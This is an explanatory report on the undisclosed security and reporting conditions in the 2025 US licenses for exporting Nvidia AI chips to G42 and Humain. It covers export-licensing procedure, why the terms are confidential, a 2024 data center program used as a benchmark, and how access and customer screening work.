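# Security conditions on the 2025 US licenses for AI chip sales to G42 and Humain

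## The November 2025 approvals and how US chip licenses work

On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it had authorized exports of advanced AI chips to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a company in Saudi Arabia. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the top product of the American chipmaker Nvidia at the time. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department has not published the text of these requirements.

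The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants such approvals. It administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, as BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the July 2026 rule that later eased G42's position. US law therefore still applies to a chip after it reaches Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

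### Who applies, and whom a license binds

The exporter normally holds the license, rather than the foreign buyer. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, requires this for export transactions. For AI chips, the exporter could be Nvidia or a company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors. The exporter tells BIS what it wants to ship, for what use, and to whom, and the license covers only those items, uses and parties. A US agent may also hold the license on behalf of a foreign buyer, in which case both are responsible for its use.

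BIS has nine days to approve an application, return it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review it. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The nominal limit for the process is 90 days, but the count pauses for steps such as checking the recipient's reliability, asking a foreign government for assurances about end use, or waiting while the applicant considers conditions BIS has proposed. BIS and the applicant can therefore negotiate conditions before a license is issued.

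Once BIS issues a license, the exporter is responsible for all its terms, except those BIS assigns to someone else. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them and, if the license requires it, get their written acknowledgment. G42 and Humain would therefore normally learn their duties from their supplier. The November statement names the two buyers but no exporter, so the public does not know who holds the licenses or how many there are.

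A license for physical goods also sets a maximum quantity and dollar value, and it generally lasts four years. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. If the applicant made a false statement to obtain the license, it is void from the day it was issued.

### Why chips for the Gulf needed a license

Most goods can be exported from the United States without a license, but advanced AI chips became an exception in stages. The United States restricted their sale to China in 2022 and a year later extended the rules to countries including the UAE, out of concern that China might get the chips through intermediaries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, Bloomberg). The 2023 revision (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023) also simplified the entry for AI chips on the US control list and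 sorted the chips into two paragraphs, ".a" for the most powerful and ".b" for a less powerful class.

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on its destination, and the EAR sort destinations into Country Groups. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for the ".a" chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. It promised a replacement, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that none was coming, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

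The worldwide license requirement is still in the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it only for certain destinations and company owners. A license is required for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country is also in one of two favored groups, A:5 and A:6. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company also needs a license, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

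D:4 is a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia is on it, and the UAE was until July 2026. That old designation, which is unrelated to AI, is the technical reason a GB300 needed a license to go to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh in November 2025, even though it could go to most of the world without one.

### The two buyers

G42, founded in 2018, runs data centers and cloud services and develops AI systems. Its subsidiaries' work includes spacecraft and a national genomics project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) lists the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake among G42's owners. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's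 president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

Before the Microsoft deal, G42 had close dealings with China. It used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that Washington regards as a security risk, and a fund associated with G42 held a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 a House committee on China asked for export controls on G42. The company replied the next month that it had divested from China. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reported that G42 also committed to US lawmakers to stop buying Chinese equipment. These steps cleared the way for Microsoft, but some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever cut its Chinese ties entirely, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

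Humain is a young company with less history to examine. It is backed by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and has publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. On the day of the approvals, it said it would acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and announced a joint venture with the US companies AMD and Cisco for up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. It also planned data centers in Saudi Arabia with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, including a 500-megawatt facility, and agreed to work with Amazon Web Services on an "AI Zone" in Riyadh.

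The allotment of 35,000 chips is less than 6 percent of the 600,000. The comparison is rough, because chips for Humain's American sites would stay in the country and so would need no export license.

### From the May framework to the November approvals

The UAE's allotment came from a deal negotiated over most of 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips, and the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. In mid-May, while President Trump was touring the Gulf, unnamed sources told Bloomberg and Reuters about a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centers in the UAE. For each facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build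 a similar one in the United States.

The document that the governments then published was much less detailed. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted on May 16, 2025, provides for a 1-gigawatt AI data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It gives the two governments 30 days to set up a working group. It refers to "robust US security standards" without listing them, and it doesn't include a number of chips. The allowance of 500,000 chips a year comes from people familiar with a draft who spoke to reporters, and both news agencies warned that the terms could still change. One of Reuters' sources said a later working group would settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip.

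Little seemed to happen over the summer. Observers blamed China's role in the region and resistance inside the US bureaucracy, according to Robert Mogielnicki's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states. TechInformed, citing Bloomberg, reported that in the autumn BIS issued the first licenses under the May agreement, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Only American companies received them. Microsoft said on November 3 that it would ship Nvidia's top chips to the UAE as part of a $15.2 billion investment there, according to *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Smith said Microsoft's approvals came with "very strict conditions." Oracle also received approvals, but G42 did not.

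Saudi Arabia's agreement came later but progressed faster. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November for the first time since 2018, and on November 18 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the memorandum gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but the White House did not specify a number of chips. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) reproduces the State Department's list of what the partnership covers, which begins with "the supply of advanced semiconductors". According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025), the Saudi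 side stressed that it could offer land, energy and a location from which AI clusters could serve customers well beyond the kingdom in return.

Commerce announced the approvals for G42 and Humain that same day, November 19. The autumn licenses had gone to Microsoft and Oracle, American companies with most of their business and executives within reach of US courts. G42 and Humain belong largely to foreign states, so the US has to rely more on the license conditions.

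G42's allotment equals about a third of its yearly share under the reported draft, if both figures count the same kind of chip. Mogielnicki wondered whether the two sides had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or whether Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. Mohammed Soliman, in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, also called the number modest, since one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. He argued that the approvals matter mainly because much larger sales can reuse the same legal mechanism.

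### What "35,000 GB300s" could mean

The official wording is "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia processors. The wording is hard to convert into a count of hardware.

A GB300 is a "superchip", a module that joins one general-purpose processor to two graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 36 of these modules, or 72 GPUs. People in the industry often use "chip" to mean a single GPU, and the phrase "Blackwell chips (GB300s)" fits either usage. The difference is a factor of two:

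| If one "GB300" means | Superchips | GPUs | Full racks | Price per GPU at $1 billion in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one superchip | 35,000 | 70,000 | about 972 | about $14,300 |
| one GPU | 17,500 | 35,000 | about 486 | about $28,600 |

The $1 billion figure comes from a Reuters report published in Business Recorder as *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). Reuters gives it as a rough value for 35,000 Blackwell chips and warns that prices vary. At that value, the two allotments together would be worth around $2 billion. A price of $14,300 per GPU looks low for Nvidia's best product, so the estimate fits the second row better. This is weak evidence, because it reflects how someone valuing the deal understood the unit, and BIS may have counted differently.

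Hawkins took "equivalent" to mean computing power equal to that of 35,000 GB300s, and Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) interprets it the same way. On that reading, the cap limits total performance and leaves the buyer some choice of chips. The EAR already define a suitable measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. If BIS used TPP, a company could buy 70,000 chips that each had half the TPP of a GB300. G42's reaction is consistent with a flexible cap, since it said the approval would support its work with AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, which all design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Commerce has not said which measure it uses. The Middle East Institute memo omits "equivalent" and describes the cap as up to 35,000 Blackwell chips.

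The approvals are usually understood to cover up to 35,000 for each company, as Bloomberg reported. Commerce wrote that "both companies" were receiving approvals for up to 35,000, which could be read strictly as a shared total.

The licenses are probably clearer than the announcement. Part 750 requires BIS to license goods in the units customary in the trade, with a dollar limit as well. An exporter may exceed the dollar value by up to 10 percent, but may not exceed the quantity. Each license should therefore list specific products and the number of each. Outsiders who can't see the licenses have to work with a range, so anyone checking whether G42 had stayed within its limit could be wrong about the limit itself by a factor of two.

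### The two ways that computing power could escape

Officials and members of Congress who opposed or questioned the sales were mainly concerned about China. Hawkins and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that critics in Washington feared China could acquire physical chips from the UAE or use chips there through the cloud.

The first is diversion in the ordinary sense. Somebody removes chips from the data center, or redirects them before they arrive, and sends them to a buyer who could not have obtained a license. The chips are small and valuable, and they work equally well elsewhere. Still, stealing hardware leaves traces, such as a gap in a rack, a serial number missing from an inventory, or a crate that has to pass through a port.

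Remote access leaves none of these. A customer rents time on the machines over the network, trains or runs a model, and downloads the results. The chips stay at the licensed site, so an inspector who counted them would find none missing. The customer may be a Chinese company, or a firm in a third country acting for one, and the operator may not know which. When the UAE deal was under discussion, it was unclear whether the Trump administration planned to stop operators there from letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

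John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked at the time for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead. People who spoke to Hawkins said that by November the bilateral agreements included terms against diverting sensitive technology to foreign adversaries, but they declined to describe the conditions on the chips for G42 and Humain.

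## What has been disclosed about the conditions, and why the text is secret

The Commerce Department described the conditions in two sentences of a statement it emailed to reporters on the evening of November 19. The first makes the approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements". In the second, Commerce says BIS "is engaging" with them about the requirements and will keep checking whether they comply. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), a short Bloomberg item, repeats these phrases and gives no further terms.

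### The official wording

The approvals are "conditioned on" the requirements, but Commerce did not say whether the companies must meet them before any chip ships or only once the chips arrive. A license can contain both kinds of requirement. If G42 has to do something first, such as finish securing a building, it could hold an approval for months without receiving any hardware. With continuing duties that start on arrival, the chips would already be in Abu Dhabi when BIS discovered a failure.

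The statement puts the duties on "both companies", although the exporter normally holds the license. BIS could have written duties for the recipients into the exporters' licenses, or made a separate agreement with each buyer. The terms for the two companies may differ even though the statement describes them together. BIS had reason to treat them differently because G42 had a record of dealings with China that Humain lacked.

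Commerce's statement mentions only security and reporting requirements. "Security" could mean guards and locked doors, defenses against hackers, vetting of staff, or limits on who may rent the machines. The statement does not specify who must report, how often or about what. Commerce calls the requirements "rigorous" but gives no standard for judging them. The statement also does not mention China, Huawei, diversion or remote access, which had been the main concerns of officials and members of Congress.

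"Is engaging" is the most ambiguous phrase. It may mean that BIS was still negotiating details with the companies when it announced the approvals, or that it was explaining finished terms to them. The rest of the statement doesn't settle this, because Commerce "has authorized" the exports in one sentence and the companies "are receiving" approvals in the next.

Licensing procedure slightly favors the second reading, because BIS normally sends its proposed conditions to an applicant before it issues a license. But a finished license can still leave details for later, for example by requiring a security plan that BIS must approve before the first shipment. G42 announced the next day that its security framework already had approval, which suggests that its terms were fairly advanced but isn't evidence about Humain's. The phrase is weak evidence that some details were still open in November 2025,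 and it doesn't indicate which ones.

The promise to monitor compliance is firmer because it names BIS as the responsible body and has no end date. It does not specify whether BIS would rely on visits, company reports or electronic tracking, and does not commit BIS to publishing any findings.

The statement also gives no duration for the requirements, no deadline for meeting them and no penalty for breaking them. The general regulations provide some of these details. For instance, a license usually lasts four years, and BIS can revoke it without notice. But an outsider cannot learn from the regulations what G42 or Humain must do to keep a license.

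### What other sources add

Bloomberg's reporting is the best evidence after the official text, but the terms against diversion that Hawkins's sources mentioned are in the agreements between the governments, which bind different parties than the licenses do. The UAE government could keep a promise to prevent diversion through its own laws or customs checks, and BIS could separately add a matching requirement to G42's license. Hawkins's sources did not say whether BIS had done so.

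The companies' statements are more specific, but they have an interest in sounding trustworthy. In a press release of November 20, G42 (2025) said that its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security controls for data centers, would govern the chips' deployment. It described the RTE as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. This wording does not establish that the license requires the RTE, and it leaves unclear who approved what, and when. Still, G42's statement is the only public claim by a party to the approvals about how a security requirement would work in practice.

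The last source is inference from what BIS has required elsewhere, or from what any sensible regulator would want. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, wrote that public standards would cover physical site security, cybersecurity and the prevention of technology leaks to restricted nations. He was describing what Commerce ought to publish, and did not claim to have seen the licenses.

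A reader could easily combine these pieces into a list of license terms that no source has given. The table shows where some plausible terms come from.

| Supposed license term | Where it comes from | What the source was describing |
|---|---|---|
| No diversion to foreign adversaries | Unnamed people who spoke to Hawkins | Agreements between governments |
| No Huawei equipment | Humain's public pledge and G42's earlier promises | Commitments the companies made themselves |
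| "Very strict conditions" | Microsoft's president | Microsoft's own export approvals |
| Use of the RTE | G42 | G42's account of how it would deploy the chips |
| Site security, cybersecurity and leak prevention | Soliman | A proposal for public standards |

Any of these could be in the licenses. BIS might well have turned an existing promise about Huawei into a binding duty, since a company could hardly object to a rule it said it was already following. But there isn't enough evidence to report a Huawei ban, or a list of banned customers or nationalities, as a condition of the November approvals. The more strongly a news story words such a claim, the more useful it is to check whether the reporter cites a license, an official, a company or another article.

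### Why BIS keeps license terms confidential

Secrecy is the legal default for US export licenses. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4820) requires the government to withhold information it obtains in connection with a license application. The rule covers the application, the license itself and information about the decision. It also covers information from reporting requirements and enforcement, so the reports G42 and Humain file should be as confidential as the terms that require them.

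The rule also blocks access through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and is the usual way to get documents from a US agency. FOIA exempts records that another statute protects, and section 1761(h) is such a statute. A journalist who asked BIS for G42's license could therefore expect a refusal even if the license contained nothing classified.

The practice of keeping export license texts secret is much older than the controls on AI chips. The export law that preceded the 2018 act had a similar clause, and ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists it among the laws that agencies have cited when denying FOIA requests. BIS would have withheld the text of an ordinary license too, so the secrecy around the Gulf licenses doesn't indicate that their terms are unusually weak or sensitive.

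The Secretary of Commerce can still release the information after determining that this is in the national interest. Commerce had already named the two buyers and their maximum allotments, details it would not normally announce for a license. Section 1761(h) also restricts only the government, so G42, Humain or their suppliers could describe their own obligations unless a contract or the license itself prevents it.

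The second way is through Congress. The act does not allow BIS to withhold license information from Congress or from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. BIS must give the information to a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction if its chairman or its ranking minority member, the most senior member from the minority party, asks for it. The minority party can therefore obtain a copy of a license without the majority's help. But committee members must keep information confidential if a company submitted it on that basis, unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

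Congress has also ordered regular reports on some licenses, but probably not those for G42 and Humain, because the requirement is aimed at companies on US restricted-party lists in arms-embargoed countries. The reports must give the end user's name and location, the estimated value, the decision on each application, and the date, location and result of any end-use checks, according to the statutory text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade law. They also have their own confidentiality clause.

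### A published benchmark: the 2024 data center program

BIS has been much more open about what it expects from foreign data centers generally. Its Validated End-User (VEU) program approves trusted foreign companies in advance, so suppliers can ship to them without a separate license for each transaction. On October 2, 2024, BIS extended the program to data centers in countries where advanced AI chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024), so the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both eligible.

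An applicant had to give BIS a detailed picture of the site and of the people who would use it. The application included:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented this
- any business or corporate ties to parties on US restriction lists, such as the Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export controls
- the physical and electronic security at each location, for example round-the-clock or third-party monitoring
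- the rules for employees' access, both to the building and to the computers
- an information security plan that covered compliance with standards from NIST, the US standards agency, as well as activity logs, staff security and the reporting of incidents
- for cloud providers, the method of identifying tenants and controlling what they could reach
- an estimate of how much computing power each type of use would need
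- the network's design and service providers, and a plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain
- the company's export control training and compliance procedures.

The estimate of computing power could help expose misuse. If an operator estimated that a weather model would need a tenth of the machines, but it used half according to the logs, BIS would have reason to ask who was really running the job.

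Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then assess the company's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign firms, and its ability to meet the terms. They would also consider whether its government had given the United States assurances about safe and secure use. BIS would send successful applicants a letter listing the goods they could receive and the conditions. It would adapt the conditions to the risks of each case.

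The Federal Register rule gives examples of these conditions. A company might have to put particular security measures in place and deny access to anyone working for an entity or country of concern, or for a party on the Entity List. It might also have to keep the computing power it supplies remotely to entities or countries of concern below set thresholds.

An approved data center could transfer its chips within the country only to another authorized site of the same company. It needed separate authorization to send them to a third party abroad.

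Before the first shipment, the exporter had to obtain a certificate from the data center about the intended use and its compliance with the program, and keep it on file. A company that reexported goods to the site from a third country had to report to BIS every six months, listing the recipient's name and address, any intermediaries, the destination, and the type, quantity and value of the goods. The data center also had to report every six months, so BIS could compare what a supplier had sent with what the data center had received.

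Applicants also had to agree to on-site reviews by US government representatives. According to the rule, these were meant to guard against misuse and diversion of "computing resources", so the reviewers could check how the machines were used as well as whether they were present. The rule sets no regular interval for visits. One of its sample conditions is a commitment to ensure reviews "as necessary", which would let BIS decide how often to visit.

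Even this program kept some terms private. BIS said it would list each approved data center by name and location in the EAR but put the specific conditions in the company's letter. The November 2025 announcement disclosed less. It named the companies and set a ceiling, but it gave no sites and no general rules that would let a reader infer the companies' likely duties.

The program may no longer exist. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided it into two types. According to an analysis on JD Supra, "universal" status was for companies headquartered in a listed group of countries, and "national" status for those based in other eligible countries. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still listed guidelines for data center applicants. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations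 that had implemented the Diffusion Rule.

Because the data center program is older than the Diffusion Rule, this rescission could have restored the 2024 version or abolished the program. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the data center framework from the section of the regulations that contained it, which would mean the program was abolished. But Gayed also writes that BIS erased the program's "cap structure", which was a feature of the 2025 version, so he may not have been distinguishing between the two versions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) says that BIS removed "most of" the Diffusion Rule, which doesn't settle whether the program survived. The program has probably ended, but a newsletter is weak evidence for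 that.

The program was in the regulations when Commerce approved the Gulf sales, and BIS had already worked through many of the problems those sales raised when it wrote the program. The officials who wrote the G42 and Humain conditions could easily have borrowed from it, but nobody has shown that they did. The program shows what BIS once thought a trusted foreign data center should accept, and anyone who saw the licenses could compare them with it.

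### The dispute over publication

Soliman argues that Commerce should publish the requirements. He says this would turn a "vague mandate" into a "clear roadmap" for the private sector, especially US chipmakers and data center operators deciding whether to invest, and would hold all trusted partners to the same protocols. He also wants a defined period between approval and delivery, because AI chips lead the market only briefly before the next generation arrives, and a long wait reduces the return on an expensive data center.

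His argument is mainly commercial, and it applies best to companies that have not yet sought a license. G42, Humain and their suppliers should already know their own terms, but a firm planning a data center in Kuwait or Kenya can't design the building to meet a standard it has never seen. Soliman hopes that the approvals will become a template for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia, which would require other countries to be able to read them.

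Publication would also help outsiders hold the companies and BIS to account. If the license required a report every six months, a member of Congress could ask in public whether the latest one had arrived. If it banned certain customers, a researcher who found one of them using the site would know it was a breach. At present, G42 can truthfully say that it complies with its license, and BIS that it is monitoring, without the public learning what compliance or monitoring involves.

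The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of particular sites. Judging by the 2024 program, a file on a data center may contain its network design and security arrangements, which a hacker or smuggler could use, and the names of its customers, which a competitor would want. Inspections are also less effective if the people being inspected know exactly what triggers a visit.

BIS also has a bargaining reason to keep the terms secret. If it accepted a softer term from one buyer in exchange for something else, and the next buyer could see this, that buyer would ask for the same. Governments may also agree in private to inspections on their territory that they would be embarrassed to accept in public. Secrecy therefore helps BIS obtain stricter terms, but it can also hide that BIS accepted weak ones.

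These arguments don't justify withholding everything. BIS could publish a general standard and keep the site plans, customer names and inspection triggers confidential, as it did with the data center program. It did something similar for China in January 2026, keeping individual licenses confidential but publishing in the Federal Register what exporters of certain AI chips would have to show. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Commerce published no such standard when it announced the approvals for G42 and Humain, whose countries Washington calls partners.

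## Conditions on who may enter, operate and rent the chips

An access condition requires a company to keep certain people away from the chips. In a data center, the company has to control who enters the building, who can log in to administer the machines, and, through its contracts, who rents the chips. A company can be strict about one of these and careless about another. For example, it could check every passport at the door but still rent chips to a customer in Shenzhen who connects over the network.

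The access terms for G42 and Humain are secret, but reporters learned some of the terms BIS set for another UAE site a year earlier.

### Microsoft's licenses for the UAE

In 2024 the US government licensed exports of advanced AI chips to a facility that Microsoft operated in the UAE as part of its partnership with G42. Verdict (2024), a business news site citing Axios, reported that Microsoft had to restrict access by people from countries under a US arms embargo and by people on BIS's lists. It said the limits were aimed particularly at people in China, the Chinese government, and people affiliated with China-based organizations. Another source said they also covered people sanctioned by the Treasury Department.

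These terms combine tests of nationality, government listing and affiliation. Microsoft could check the first with a passport and the second by looking up a name on the list. Affiliation is harder to establish, because a consultant may have several clients and mention only one.

The secondhand wording also leaves unclear whether the restriction covers a Chinese citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for a French company. That person is "from" an embargoed country, but is neither in China nor affiliated with a Chinese organization. It is also unclear whether "access" to the facility meant only physical entry or included remote login.

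The license is the nearest reported precedent for the November 2025 approvals, but under it Microsoft, an American company, ran the site and did the screening. G42 wanted to own the chips as well as house them, so BIS would have to rely on G42's staff for that work.

Microsoft's later approvals add little information about the conditions. Brad Smith said in November 2025 that they came with "very strict conditions", but he could have meant the 2024 terms, a tighter version of them, or something new.

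### The door of the building

The people who enter a data center include the operator's engineers and guards, cleaners, contractors who service the cooling and power systems, installers sent by the chip supplier, and visiting customers. The operator's security staff normally check them, and an access condition determines what the staff check for.

G42 screens customers, workers and visitors thoroughly and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The article appeared in October, when G42 was still waiting for its licenses. It does not identify the lists G42 checks names against or say whether the UAE government helps with background checks.

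A nationality rule is easy to apply, but it is a crude test of loyalty. It excludes Chinese engineers who have no connection with their government and admits an Emirati or European technician paid by a Chinese company. The rule Semafor describes also covers only workers, so a Chinese visitor or customer who passed the screening could apparently still be admitted.

The most obvious failure is theft of hardware, which an inventory should reveal. Others are harder to notice. Suppose a cooling contractor sends a substitute at short notice, and the guards let him in because they know the firm. He spends an hour near the racks and plugs a small device into a maintenance port. No chip is missing afterwards, and the visitor log lists the right company on the right day.

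G42 has tried to limit what such a person could reach. Semafor reports that the computing part of G42's data centers is physically separate from all other systems, including the security cameras and the cooling, so an attacker who found a flaw in a camera would not have a direct path to the servers. This separation would help less against the substitute technician if he worked in the server room. G42 also built the facilities entirely with hardware from Western countries, to avoid a hidden Chinese entry point, or "backdoor".

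### The administrator's login

Administrators assign machines to customers, create accounts and install software, and they may be able to read or change the logs of what everyone else has done. They can work remotely, so a license condition that covered only physical entry would not cover a support engineer in another country. This is probably why BIS asked applicants to its 2024 data center program about access to the computers as well as the site.

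The same names may be checked for account access as for entry to the building, but the process is different. The company vets a person once, when it grants the account, and its software must then check at every login whether that account may perform a particular task. Suppliers complicate this, because a data center may need help from the companies that made its servers or networking equipment.

In a 2026 announcement, G42 listed "physical and logical access controls", personnel screening, "strict authorization protocols", and continuous monitoring and logging as parts of the RTE. Logical controls work through software, such as passwords and permissions. In the announcement, G42 also mentioned "segregation mechanisms" to keep use of the chips within the rules, but did not explain how they work.

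G42 says the controls align with the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that the US standards agency publishes for federal computer systems. The catalog covers many of the problems an administrator can cause, with controls for giving each user only the permissions the job requires, dividing sensitive tasks between several people, and protecting logs from alteration. An organization selects controls according to how much harm a breach could do, and an assessor can test whether each one works.

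G42 says it aligns with the catalog's principles, which is a weaker claim than having passed such an assessment. Its announcement does not name an assessor or list the controls G42 selected, so outsiders can't tell whether the company follows the catalog closely or has used it as general guidance.

Semafor also reports that the computing systems use "military-level" FIPS 140-2 encryption. FIPS 140-2 is a US government standard for testing encryption products, and many ordinary commercial products meet it. Such encryption protects data from someone who steals a disk or intercepts traffic on a cable. It offers little protection against an administrator with valid permissions, because the system decrypts data for authorized users.

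An attacker could get in with a stolen password, or a real administrator could open an account in an approved customer's name, give the login to someone else, and delete the records. To make this harder, the person who opens accounts should not also control the logs.

Internal controls like these can stop an intruder or a corrupt employee, but they can't be relied on when the company's own leadership wants to break the rules. G42's security team answers to G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Humain's would answer to a company backed by the Saudi state. BIS would therefore need information that does not depend entirely on the company's management.

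### The paying customer

When Commerce approved the sales in November 2025, US export rules did not generally restrict who could rent chips in a foreign data center. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly reasoned that a foreigner who used a program on a US server, but could not download it, had not received an export.

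License conditions therefore mattered most for controlling who could rent the chips. If G42's license did not restrict whom it could rent to, G42 could have rented its GB300s to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China requires customer screening that follows "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). The rule's example of an unauthorized party is one prohibited under part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular end users and end uses. BIS could have put similar wording in the Gulf licenses, but the rule is not evidence that it did.

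Know-your-customer checks come from banking. The operator's sales or compliance staff find out who the customer is, who owns it, where its money comes from and how it plans to use the chips, and compare the names with government lists. The main weakness of these checks is that much of this information comes from the customer. A newly registered company in Dubai might rent several hundred GPUs, saying they are for drug research, and then resell the time by the hour to an AI lab in Hangzhou. Because the company is on no list and pays its bills, G42's staff could follow their procedure correctly and still give the lab access to the chips.

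Monitoring offers a second chance to catch this. According to Semafor, G42's facilities collect telemetry, or wide-ranging data on what happens inside them, and staff can watch for anomalies in real time. For example, a change in computing load could suggest that a customer is building an AI model large enough to raise national security concerns. If the supposed drug company appeared to be training a large language model, G42 staff could question it.

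The telemetry would show what the machines were doing more reliably than who was behind it. A large training run for a permitted American customer could look the same as one for a disguised Chinese customer. A careful evader could also split the work among several accounts so that none looked unusual. G42 also earns money from the customers it would have to investigate, although losing its chip supply would hurt it far more than losing one customer.

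### Whether BIS approved G42's controls

G42's claim that the RTE was "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines also appears, without attribution to the company, in *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, an item from the UAE radio station Dubai Eye 103.8. A reader might therefore take it for an established fact. Commerce's November 19 statement does not name the RTE or any other security program.

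The claim could be true in several ways. BIS may have reviewed the RTE while considering the November licenses and accepted it as a way of meeting their conditions. It may have accepted the controls earlier, since Semafor reports that G42 obtained licenses for Nvidia chips with these measures under the Biden administration. Or BIS may have made no decision, and G42 may mean only that it judges the RTE to satisfy BIS's published guidance.

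In its 2026 announcement, G42 instead said that it had developed the RTE "in close coordination with, and under the guidance of," the US and UAE governments. This could be true whether or not the RTE was approved. G42 also said that the RTE allows companies to deploy US technology in compliance with their licenses, and it introduced the proposed monitoring system, the COP, as an addition to the RTE.

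A G42 spokesperson told Semafor in October 2025 that the company had built its security frameworks "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". BIS had not yet issued the November approvals, so the spokesperson must have meant the terms of earlier licenses or terms that G42 expected. Semafor's article does not use the name RTE, but it probably describes the same system, because its controls overlap heavily with those G42 later listed.

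The article also gives G42 a motive for these controls besides satisfying the US government. It traces them to the 2018 Cloud Act, which requires US technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal investigations even if they store it abroad. China has similar laws, and the UAE saw both countries' laws as a threat to its control over its data. The same concern may make the UAE reluctant to let BIS see what G42's customers are doing.

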